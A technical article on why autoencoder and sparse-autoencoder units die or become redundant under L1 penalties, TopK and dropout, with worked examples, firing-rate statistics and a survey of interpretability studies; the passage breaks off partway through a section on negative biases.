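# Dead and redundant features in autoencoders trained with sparsity penalties or dropout

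## Autoencoders, their filters, and the penalties used in training

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that a network that copies its input perfectly is of little use. Designers therefore restrict the network so that it can copy only approximately and has to learn regularities in the data to keep its errors small. Most people who study autoencoders care more about these regularities than about the copy. In autoencoders trained on images, single elements of the hidden layer often learn to detect edges or pen strokes. In those trained on the internal states of a language model, some learn to detect Arabic text or scientific citations.

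A dead feature responds to no input, and a redundant feature responds to nearly the same inputs as another. Both faults appear in networks trained with a sparsity penalty, which favours small values or few nonzero ones, or with dropout, which removes random parts of the network during training. Designers add these methods to make the features simple and separate.

### Units, filters and the reconstruction loss

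Let the input x be a list of n numbers, for instance the brightness of n pixels. The hidden layer has m units. Unit i has one weight for each input number, and this list of weights, wᵢ, is its filter. The unit multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant bᵢ, its bias. The result is the pre-activation:

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

A nonlinearity then turns the pre-activation into the unit's activation hᵢ. The usual choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

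hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

A unit fires on an input when hᵢ is above zero. A negative bias makes firing harder, because the weighted sum has to exceed the bias's magnitude. Many older autoencoders use a sigmoid instead, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that never reaches zero.

In the decoder, each unit has a second list of n numbers, dᵢ. The decoder scales each dᵢ by the unit's activation and adds the results, together with an output bias c:

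x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ + c

The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared differences between input and copy, ‖x − x̂‖². Training changes the weights and biases in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.

A picture of four pixels is enough to see this at work. Suppose the top two pixels have brightness 1 and 0.8 and the bottom two have 0 and 0.2, so x = (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2). Unit 1 looks at the top row, with filter (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and bias −0.1. Unit 2 looks at the bottom row, with filter (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and bias −0.2. The pre-activations are

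z₁ = 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8

z₂ = 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1

After the ReLU, h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0, so only the first unit fires. Suppose the decoder draws the top row for unit 1, d₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the bottom row for unit 2, d₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1), with c = 0. The copy is then (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). It differs from the input by 0.2 at the first and last pixels, so the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

### Two penalties called L1

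"L1" is shorthand for a sum of absolute values. Someone who adds an L1 penalty to an autoencoder might be summing either of two things. Weight L1 sums the weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Some versions count the decoder's weights as well.) Activation L1 sums the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

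Weight L1 pushes individual weights to zero, so each filter depends on few pixels, while activation L1 pushes responses to zero, so few units fire on any one input. In the four-pixel example, the encoder weights add up to 2 for every picture. The activations add up to 0.8 for the picture above and to 0 for a blank one, where both pre-activations are negative.

The example also shows how activation L1 changes the activations. With the decoder fixed, the best activations for reconstruction alone are h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.1, with a loss of 0.04. Adding activation L1 with λ = 0.4 lowers both by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0, which are the values the encoder produced. The penalty creates the sparsity the designer wanted by removing the weak response, but it also shrinks the strong one, so the top row comes out darker than it should. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic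 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note this shrinkage as a side effect of L1 and describe several later designs that separate the choice of units from the size of their activations.

The network can also lower an L1 penalty on activations without making them sparser. With ReLU units, it can halve all its activations and double all the decoder vectors dᵢ, which halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing every dᵢ at length one.

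A filter can have sparse weights without having sparse activations, and vice versa. A filter whose only non-zero weight is on a central pixel may fire on almost every handwritten digit, while one with hundreds of non-zero weights may fire on one digit in a thousand. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville illustrate the distinction with two small matrix products in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, another chapter of the textbook. In the first, 20 of the 30 weights are zero, but none of the entries in the vector they multiply are. In the second, 29 of the 30 weights are non-zero, but only two of the vector's six entries are. They add that a penalty on activations also constrains the weights, but indirectly and in a complicated way.

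Some papers confuse penalties on weights with penalties on activations. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, penalize the weights but state that this "promotes sparsity within the hidden layer responses". That claim is even harder to defend because their units are sigmoids, and a sigmoid unit whose weights and bias are all zero outputs 0.5 for every input. *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes a sparsity constraint "on the weights" that lets only a few units be active per input, but its formula acts on activations. A result reported for "L1" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, which the text sometimes contradicts.

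That formula belongs to a third family of penalties, common with sigmoid units. It pulls each unit's average activation over the training set towards a small target such as 0.05. Makhzani and Frey (2013) observe in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that, because the average is taken over inputs separately for each unit, each unit can be quiet on most inputs while some particular input still activates a great many units at once.

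### TopK and dropout

Makhzani and Frey's own method, now usually called TopK, drops the penalty and imposes sparsity directly. For each input, the autoencoder computes all m pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. It reconstructs the input from those k and sends the error back only through them. In the four-pixel example with k = 1, it keeps unit 1 and sets unit 2 to zero. The designer can choose the number of active units without searching for the λ that produces it, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. However, a unit outside the top k receives no correction from that input, which is one way for units to die.

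With a fixed k, a simple input activates as many units as a complicated one. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer JumpReLU, a ReLU variant in which each unit has its own learned threshold. The unit outputs its pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold, and zero if it is below. Their penalty counts the active units instead of summing their activations, so that number can vary between inputs.

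Dropout was introduced for a different reason, to keep networks from fitting their training examples too closely. For every training example, it draws a random mask of ones and zeros and multiplies either the inputs or the hidden units by it. Dropout on inputs sets some of the pixels to zero, but the loss still compares the copy with the complete picture, so the network has to fill in the missing pixels. Dropout on units sets some of the hᵢ to zero, and the decoder has to reconstruct the picture from the rest. If the mask sets unit 1 to zero in the four-pixel example, the copy is blank and the loss rises from 0.08 to 1.68.

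Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the typical probability of keeping a unit as 0.8 for inputs and 0.5 for hidden units. After training, no units are masked, so one multiplies the weights leaving each unit by the probability of keeping it to compensate for the larger number of active units. Autoencoder experiments do not always use these settings. *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) uses a rate of 0.5 on both the input and hidden layers. Masking inputs and masking hidden units pose different problems for the network, so "trained with dropout" is nearly as ambiguous as "trained with L1".

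Dropout on units also produces zeros, but at random and only during training. TopK sets units to zero based on the input, both during and after training. The dropout procedure itself does not require that few units fire once the masks are removed.

### From pictures of filters to lists of texts

For years, researchers mostly trained autoencoders on images. MNIST, the most common dataset, holds 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. A unit that takes such a digit as input has 784 weights, one for each pixel, so its filter can be drawn as a picture of the same size. A good filter shows something like a pen stroke. One can quickly see from these pictures what a training method does. Makhzani and Frey found that their filters showed very local marks with k = 100, and that the strokes grew longer as they lowered k to 40. In *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014), an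 autoencoder with 250 units and no noise on inputs or units tended to learn filters without interesting structure, which is roughly why people began using penalties and dropout.

Researchers judge filters by eye, and the network with the most readable filters may not be the one that reconstructs images best. Prabhushankar and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 by 8 pixel colour patches from 1,000 photographs and compared three weight penalties. With an L1 penalty, the filters had no obvious meaning. The same was true with a penalty on squared weights, though that network reconstructed a test image better than the L1 network did. Combining the two penalties produced filters that the researchers could sort into colours, colour gradients and edges, but the reconstruction was worse than with the squared-weight penalty alone.

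The second use, which became popular in 2023, is to analyze the activations inside another neural network. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know what these numbers encode, but examining them one neuron at a time works badly. In a small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, which can work because only a few features are present at any one time.

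If that is right, an autoencoder with many more units than the model has neurons, and with few of them active at once, might separate the features again. This is called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation samples from a model layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs on them with activation L1. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 units (called "latents" in the literature on language models), and the researchers examined one with 4,096 most closely. SAEs have since become common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released by the team behind the Qwen language models, provides SAEs for every layer of seven models. Each SAE has 32,000 to 128,000 units and uses TopK with k at 50 or 100. In the smallest, with k at 50, roughly one unit in 650 is active on a given token.

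Drawing the filter of such a unit doesn't help a person interpret it, because the weights now refer to neurons and the picture would be unrecognisable. Researchers instead run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the unit fires most strongly, and look for what they share. Because there are tens of thousands of units, they use another language model to do this. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The labelling model sees texts with high and low activations and proposes a description. A model then judges whether the description applies to new texts, and the agreement between these judgements and the unit's real activations gives a score. One unit in the paper's examples is labelled "Byzantine Empire" and fires on passages in English, French and Spanish.

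The usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is still disputed. Peng and colleagues report an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, in which classifiers that used SAE activations did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. They reply that this tests the wrong thing, because simpler tools can find a concept that is already known, while SAEs are useful for listing concepts that nobody thought to ask about. That defence seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the quality of the list, which is worse if some features never fire and so represent no concept, or if features that fire together represent the same concept, as they may.

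*Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Enhancing Diversity in Feature Extraction* (Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada, 2019) compared pictures of filters from autoencoders with 256 units trained on MNIST. L1 and dropout left some dead filters, while a diversity penalty, which grows when filters resemble one another, gave cleaner ones. The comparison leaves open whether this holds for larger networks and other datasets, and whether it matters to someone who wants to interpret the features.

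## What a dead unit is and how it looks in a picture of the weights

A unit is dead if its activation is zero on every input in a stated set. A picture of its filter shows the weights but not the bias or the inputs, so picking out dead units from a page of filters is guesswork. Some dead units have filters that look normal, and some units with blank filters are not dead.

### Dead on which inputs?

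Researchers can test every input in a small dataset. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, trained autoencoders on 50,000 MNIST digits and called a unit dead if it stayed inactive on all of them. When there are billions of inputs, researchers check only a window of them. Bricken and colleagues checked at intervals during training whether each unit had fired in the previous 12,500 steps. Each step used 8,192 activation vectors, so a dead unit was one that had stayed inactive on about 102 million vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a test of sparse autoencoders on artificial data, used a window of one million samples.

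The length of the window matters a great deal. If a unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance that it stays silent on N of them is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

For three firing rates and three windows, this gives:

| The unit fires on | Silent on 10,000 inputs | Silent on 1 million | Silent on 102.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10,000 | 37% | almost never | almost never |
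| 1 input in 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 1 input in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% | 0.004% |

In an autoencoder with 1,000 units at each of these rates, all 3,000 units fire sometimes, but a test on 10,000 inputs, the size of the MNIST test set, would count about 2,270 of them as dead. A test on a million inputs would count about 905, and the longest test would probably count none. A count of dead units is therefore nearly meaningless without a window. Rare units are those that fire so seldom that a short test counts them as dead.

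A unit that has been silent on N independent inputs may still fire on others, but the formula gives 95% confidence that its firing rate is below about 3/N. For 102.4 million inputs, that is one in 34 million.

In real text, words on the same subject cluster together. A unit for a rare subject may fire forty times in one document and then not for a million documents, so it is more likely to be silent throughout a window than the formula predicts. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by taking 250 tokens from each text and shuffling them. If the window falls within training, the weights also change from step to step, so a unit that fired at the start of the window may be unable to fire by the end. Testing with the weights frozen avoids this.

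### Sparse codes in which every unit takes part

Dead units can make an autoencoder look sparser than it is. Arpit and colleagues measure sparsity by the average activation fraction, which is the share of all pairs of an input and a unit in which the unit is active. Suppose two autoencoders have 1,000 units each. In one, every unit is active on 5% of the images. In the other, 50 units are active on every image and 950 are dead. Both have an average activation fraction of 0.05 and an average of 50 active units per image, but only the first has what Arpit and colleagues call a sparse distributed representation, in which all units take part. They therefore tracked the fraction of dead units alongside the average activation fraction.

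Arpit and colleagues' theory explains why the bias matters so much for sparsity. If the inputs average to zero, so does the weighted sum wᵢ · x, whatever the filter. Without a bias, a unit can be inactive on most inputs only if the remaining few raise its weighted sum strongly, and a filter of bounded length limits how much they can raise it. A negative bias lets the unit be inactive on most inputs without such a strong response to the rest. Arpit and colleagues prove that if a penalty pushes the bias down harder than the reconstruction loss can push it up, the average pre-activation falls at each training step.

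The experiments used autoencoders with 1,000 units, trained on MNIST and on small colour patches. One group had a contractive penalty, which discourages hidden activations from changing when the input changes slightly. For ReLU units this penalty puts no direct pressure on the bias. As expected, when the filters were fixed at length one, the average activation fraction stayed the same at every penalty strength. Another group learned to reconstruct clean images from copies with random noise added, and more noise made the activations sparser. Here the number of dead units began to rise only once the average activation fraction had fallen to about 0.05. When the filters could have any length, the fraction did not go below 0.1.

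An autoencoder can become quite sparse before its units start to die, at least in this setting. But a falling bias can also kill a unit with a good filter, if it falls so far that no input can make the unit fire.

### A dead unit can have a good filter, and a live one can have none

In the four-pixel example, unit 2 has the filter (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). No pixel is brighter than 1, so the weighted sum is at most 1. With a bias of −0.9, the unit fires only if the two bottom pixels add up to more than 1.8, so it may fire rarely. With a bias of −1.2, its pre-activation is at most −0.2, so it never fires. The filter is the same in both cases and shows a bright bottom row.

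This example also shows that one can sometimes prove a unit dead without any data. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted sum is the sum of the filter's positive weights. If the bias plus this sum is below zero, a ReLU unit can't fire on any possible image. Most dead units don't meet this condition, because real images never come close to producing the largest sum.

Now suppose that all the weights are zero, so the pre-activation is just the bias. If the bias is zero or negative, a ReLU unit is dead. If the bias is positive, the unit fires with the same strength on every input and always adds the same multiple of dᵢ to the copy. The output bias c could add that constant instead, so the unit carries no information, but it doesn't meet the definition of a dead unit because it still fires.

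Sigmoid units are harder to classify because their output never reaches zero, so strictly speaking none of them is dead. Arpit and colleagues count a sigmoid unit as active only when its output exceeds 0.1, and a ReLU unit when its output exceeds zero. A sigmoid unit with a zero filter has a constant output that depends on its bias, which is 0.5 if the bias is 0 and 0.05 if the bias is about −2.94. With the 0.1 threshold, the first unit counts as always active and the second as dead, though both are equally useless.

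The threshold can also classify useful units as dead. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, trace a handwritten 2 through a small network of sigmoid units. The two dominant units in the first layer have activations of 0.12 and 0.13. The four dominant units in the second layer have activations between 0.06 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 would count them as inactive, yet the network classifies the digit correctly with a probability of 99.62%. For sigmoid units, it is better to measure how much the activation varies between inputs, because a unit with a constant output does not help distinguish them, however high that output is.

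The penalty that pulls each unit's average activation towards a small target doesn't rule out such units either. If the target is 0.05, a unit that outputs exactly 0.05 on every input incurs no penalty.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues expected each unit to end up either meaningful or completely dead. They measured each unit's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two humps. In one of their autoencoders, the main hump lay around one token in 100,000 and the other around one in 10 million. They called this second hump the ultralow-density cluster. They reported informally that almost all units in the main hump were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were.

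These units are easily mistaken for live ones. A unit with a density of one in 10 million fires about ten times in a window of 102 million inputs, and a single firing is enough to keep it out of the count of dead units. Bricken and colleagues describe some of the units this count misses as "de facto dead". They found that more of the cluster died with longer training, which suggests that many of its units were already dying.

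Density alone doesn't always separate the two groups. In small experiments the humps were often clearly apart, but in large autoencoders with a strong L1 penalty they often overlapped. Bricken and colleagues could still separate the groups by looking at each unit's bias and at how closely its encoder and decoder vectors matched.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, repeated the work on another small language model and described the results in a comment published with the paper. He found no dead units, but more than half of his units fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same filter. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in different directions. He found the same shared filter direction when he trained with a different random seed, and took this as a sign that it reflected something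 real in the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he forced an autoencoder to avoid that direction, it developed another cluster of rare units around a different direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company where Bricken and colleagues did their work, offer an explanation. Some neurons in the language model are weakly active on the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed bias from its input before encoding, which leaves each of these neurons with a consistent non-zero value. A weight of the opposite sign then lowers the unit's pre-activation on every input. For example, if the value is always 0.2, a weight of −1 has the same effect as lowering the unit's encoder bias by 0.2.

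According to this account, the rare units never learned a useful decoder vector. Whenever one fired, training pushed its activation down, which shrank its weights on the other neurons and strengthened the weights that acted as a negative bias. Useful units have similar weights on the weakly active neurons, but they also have large weights elsewhere. According to the notes, the L1 penalty kills units before they learn a useful direction.

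I find no conflict between this and Nanda's result with different seeds.

Which neurons are weakly active depends on the language model, which was the same each time. The two faults can also occur together, as in Nanda's units, which were nearly dead and had nearly identical filters.

A unit that rarely fires might still represent a rare concept, and this is difficult to rule out on real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could rule it out because they generated their data from 16,384 known features. Their autoencoders had 4,096 units, so there were four features for every unit, enough to keep every unit in use. Two variants of TopK still had units that counted as dead over a million samples, mostly when only about 15 units were active per input. Many of these units fired occasionally, but much less often than the test required. The rarest feature in the data has a firing probability of one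 in 2,000, so it should appear about 500 times in a million samples. A unit that stays silent for that long can't be tracking any of the features properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders settle into poor solutions. Their L1 autoencoders did not have this problem as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

### Units that are nearly always on

Other units do the opposite and fire on a large share of inputs. They look like failures too, because units in a sparse autoencoder are supposed to fire rarely, and the texts that activate one of these units often have no obvious theme. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied units that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Calling these units "always on" is imprecise, since most of them are off much of the time.

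They wanted to know whether dense units come from the training method or from the language model. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then removed the directions represented by the autoencoder's dense units from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on what was left had far fewer dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary units, dense units appeared again. This held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 units. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense units, whereas it did kill off units in Bricken and colleagues' ultralow-density cluster.

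Many dense units come in pairs with nearly opposite filters. A ReLU-type unit can't output a negative number, so the autoencoder needs two units to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues could also say what some of the units do:

- Some follow the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some affect how confident the model is in its next prediction.
- In the last layers, some make the model more or less likely to continue with a word that starts with a particular letter.
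- In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

The model uses information like this nearly all the time, so it makes sense that these units are seldom off. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense units, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. There is similar reason for caution in Anthropic's notes, which describe a test of a penalty that stops growing once an activation is large. The penalty improved the balance between sparsity and accuracy, but it produced many more units with high firing rates, and the features were much harder to interpret. It therefore makes sense to examine a unit that fires often, but its firing rate is a poor reason to delete it.

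### How a filter becomes a picture

A picture of a filter shows each weight as a shade of grey. Ayinde and Zurada use a common convention in which −1 is black, 0 is mid-grey and +1 is white. If the same scale applies to every filter, a filter whose weights are all zero appears as a flat grey square.

Many plotting programs can instead stretch each filter separately, so that its lowest weight becomes black and its highest white. This makes the shape of faint filters easier to see, but it also magnifies the tiny weights in an almost empty one. Suppose all the weights of a filter lie between −0.001 and 0.001. On a common scale with 256 shades from −1 to 1, each shade covers about 0.008, so the square looks flat. Stretched separately, the same weights run from black to white and look like television static. If the weights are all exactly zero, there is no range to stretch, and the result depends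 on the program. Ayinde and Zurada write in their captions that the weights are scaled to the range from −1 to 1, but not whether all filters share one scaling factor.

Captions can also mislead by giving one colour two meanings. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2015) shows filters from four methods under a single caption. According to the caption, black pixels are negative weights, but the black squares in one panel are units with zero weights, which should be grey on the stated scale.

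The following table gives the appearance of several kinds of unit, assuming that the drawing program works as described.

| Unit | Picture on a common scale | Picture stretched separately | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weights almost zero, negative bias | flat grey | static | zero: dead |
| Sigmoid, weights almost zero, bias 0 | flat grey | static | about 0.5 on every input |
| ReLU, pen-stroke filter, bias far too low | pen stroke | pen stroke | zero: dead |
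| ReLU, pen-stroke filter, bias slightly too low | pen stroke | pen stroke | above zero on a few inputs |
| ReLU, never fired, still has its initial random weights | faint static | static | zero: dead |

A flat square shows that a unit's weights are nearly equal, but only the unit's activations can show whether it is dead. This also applies to the MNIST pictures that Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada published in 2019.

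### Why the edges of MNIST filters look noisy

Even a healthy filter may have static around its edges. The reason follows from the training rule, and what comes next is a derivation from that rule rather than an experimental result. Many pixels near the border of an MNIST image, especially in the corners, are zero in every picture. Let xⱼ be such a pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from pixel j to unit i is

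∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = Σ δᵢ xⱼ

The sum runs over the training examples, and δᵢ measures how a small change in the pre-activation zᵢ affects the loss. Because xⱼ is always zero, every term is zero, and the weight keeps its random initial value throughout training.

Activation L1 doesn't change this, because it affects only δᵢ. Dropout on inputs doesn't either, because it replaces a zero with a zero. A penalty on the weights does change it, because it acts on wᵢⱼ directly. Suppose the weight starts at 0.04, the learning rate is 0.01 and λ is 0.001. With plain gradient descent, weight L1 subtracts 0.00001 at each step, so the weight reaches zero after 4,000 steps. A penalty on squared weights removes a fixed proportion, 0.002% per step in this example, so after 4,000 steps the weight is still 92% of its initial value. Two autoencoders could therefore have equally good pen strokes in the middle of their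 filters and yet look very different, because a penalty has shrunk the edge weights in only one of them.

A ReLU unit that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so without a weight penalty its filter stays as it was when the unit died. An L1 penalty on the weights shrinks the filter until its square in the picture is flat. A flat square may therefore have once shown a useful pen stroke, and you can't tell from the picture alone whether the filter emptied before or after the unit died.

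Two common set-up choices change how the border looks. Some autoencoders use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. Training the decoder to output zero at the border then shrinks the static there whenever the unit fires. Researchers may also subtract the average brightness of the whole dataset from every pixel. The border pixels then have a constant negative value, so their weights act as an extra bias, much like the weights on weakly active neurons in Anthropic's account. If training pushes a unit to stop firing, these weights all rise together, and the filter's border becomes lighter.

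### Early attempts to make filters readable

Before sparse autoencoders were used on language models, several groups tried to get clearer pictures by changing the penalty on the weights. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalized only negative weights. If all weights are positive, the parts of an image can't cancel one another, so each unit should learn a recognizable part. When they trained 196 sigmoid units on MNIST, the filters showed strokes and dots, while those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed blurred digits or large pieces of them. The reconstruction error also fell from 7.50 to 1.88. On photographs of faces, a stronger penalty divided them into smaller parts.

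They also tried to measure the sparsity of the filters instead of relying on the eye. Their measure compares the sum of a filter's absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, with its length, ‖w‖₂. The usual form for n weights is

sparseness = (√n − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√n − 1)

A filter with a single non-zero weight scores 1, and one whose weights all have the same size scores 0. The penalty on negative weights made the filters sparser by this measure. But the measure doesn't help much in finding dead units, because it is undefined for a filter whose weights are all zero and doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. A 784-pixel filter of normally distributed noise scores about 0.21, whether the noise is strong or too faint to see.

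Hosseini-Asl and colleagues measured sparsity by how close each unit's average activation came to the target of 0.05. A unit that always outputs 0.05 would score perfectly, so this result doesn't rule out useless units either.

Ayinde and Zurada noticed that many small negative weights survived this method, because a squared penalty hardly affects weights that are already small, so they added an L1 penalty on the negative weights. The filters became more local, and the reconstruction error was lower on average than with the other methods, although the older penalty did better with more than 400 units. They ran this comparison only once. A classifier built on the new, more readable filters and then trained further classified 97.4% of MNIST digits correctly, the same as with the older penalty.

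Prabhushankar and colleagues tried the elastic net, which combines L1 with a penalty on squared weights, on colour patches because L1 alone tends to keep one of several correlated filters. On their test image, the reconstruction scored 23.57 decibels with L1 alone and 29.09 with the squared penalty alone, so the L1 network had about 3.6 times the mean squared error. They give no figure for the elastic net.

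They sorted the elastic-net filters automatically by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far from the average and the rest are close to it. Filters above 5 counted as edges and those below 2 as colours. This works only if the filters are already meaningful. Random weights drawn evenly from a fixed range have a kurtosis of 1.8, so an untrained filter with such weights would be counted as a colour filter.

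Some evidence for the elastic net doesn't depend on looking at pictures. Prabhushankar and colleagues used the filters to predict how people rate images with distorted colours. For the mildest distortion, the correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for the elastic net, 0.56 for L1 and 0.08 for the squared penalty. For the strongest distortion, the three were close, with L1 slightly ahead at 0.62. These correlations measure how useful a whole set of filters is, and a set can score well even if many of its units are dead.

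## How an L1 penalty can silence a unit

An L1 penalty on either activations or weights can leave a unit dead. When the penalty is on activations, representing a weak feature adds more to the penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error, so each time a unit fires on one, training makes the next firing less likely. Under a weight penalty, every unit has a stable point where all its weights are zero, and training can leave a unit there even if larger weights would lower the loss.

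### How activation L1 removes weak features

Suppose an input contains a feature with strength s, and one unit represents that feature. The unit's decoder vector has length one and points in exactly the right direction, so an activation of z leaves a squared error of (s − z)². With activation L1, the loss is

L(z) = (s − z)² + λz

Its slope is λ − 2(s − z), which is zero at z = s − λ/2. If s is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every z above zero, so the loss is lowest at zero. The best activation is therefore

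z = max(0, s − λ/2)

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets an activation of 0. Encoding the weaker feature with an activation of 0.1 would raise the loss from 0.16 to 0.19. The penalty subtracts λ/2 from each feature's strength and sets negative results to 0, a rule statisticians call soft thresholding. In the four-pixel example, the L1 penalty on activations lowered each activation by λ/4 instead of λ/2 because the decoder vectors had a squared length of 2.

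Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the same rule and point out that the loss of activation doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, so a feature in half of all inputs loses as much as one in a millionth of them. They trained SAEs with 2,048 units on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Their loss function divides the squared error by the number of input dimensions, 512, so with λ = 0.002 the rule subtracts about 0.51 from every activation. In the first five layers, the SAEs' reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of their inputs, and in the last layer more than 99%. The number of units that never fired ranged from 6 in the last layer to 422 in the third, which also had the shortest reconstructions relative to its inputs. This pattern fits the rule, although six layers are not much evidence.

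Wright and Sharkey partly repaired the shrinkage after training. They multiplied each activation by a learned factor and retrained the decoder without a penalty, which lowered the squared error by 9%. Weak features needed the largest factors, as the rule predicts, but so did frequent features, which the rule doesn't predict. The dead and nearly dead units did not change significantly, and no factor can help a dead unit because its activation is zero.

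### Why a dead unit stays dead

The rule gives the best activation for an input, but gradient descent has to reach it by changing the weights and the bias. Take a unit with a single weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and let the feature always appear with strength 0.4. As before, λ is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. At first the copy is perfect, so only the penalty has a slope. The first step subtracts 0.1 from the bias and 0.04 from the weight, and later steps continue in the same direction:

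| Firings so far | Weight | Bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.85 | −0.36 | −0.02 |

After seven firings, the unit no longer responds. It is dead if the feature's strength never exceeds 0.4 in the data. If the feature sometimes appeared with strength 2, the unit would still fire on those inputs, and training would move its activation on them towards 1.5.

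The gradients show why it can't recover. For unit i and one input, they are

∂L/∂wᵢ = gᵢx

∂L/∂bᵢ = gᵢ

∂L/∂dᵢ = −2hᵢ(x − x̂)

Here gᵢ is λ − 2dᵢ · (x − x̂) if the unit fires, and zero if it doesn't. Once the unit is silent on every input, its filter, bias and decoder vector all stop changing. If the designer then lowers λ to 0.4, the best activation for the feature rises to 0.2, but the unit stays at zero because λ no longer affects its gradient. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dead units as "stuck" for this reason. In autoencoders that subtract a shared bias from the input, a change in that bias can occasionally make a dead unit fire again.

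At λ = 1, the death in this example does no harm, since the feature was too weak to be worth encoding. But potentially useful units can die the same way early in training. The formula for gᵢ shows that each firing lowers the activation unless dᵢ · (x − x̂) is above λ/2, so the decoder vector has to match what is missing from the copy. A random decoder vector in 512 dimensions typically captures only about 4% of the missing part's length. With λ = 1, the missing part would need a length of about 11 before a typical new unit stopped losing activation.

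Training also turns the decoder vector towards the missing part, but in steps proportional to hᵢ, so the vector turns more slowly as the activation shrinks. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the ultralow-density cluster, that L1 kills units before their decoder vectors reach a useful direction. The average of the data, or noise during training, can also kill a unit by holding its pre-activation below zero.

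### Negative biases in trained autoencoders

A ReLU unit can follow the soft-threshold rule exactly if its filter has length one and its bias is −λ/2. Training with an L1 penalty on activations should therefore produce negative biases, but they are also common with other methods. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, report that biases tend to take on large negative values in many applications. They show this for a sigmoid autoencoder with a contractive penalty and a ReLU autoencoder with dropout on half of its inputs, both trained on small colour patches from CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs.

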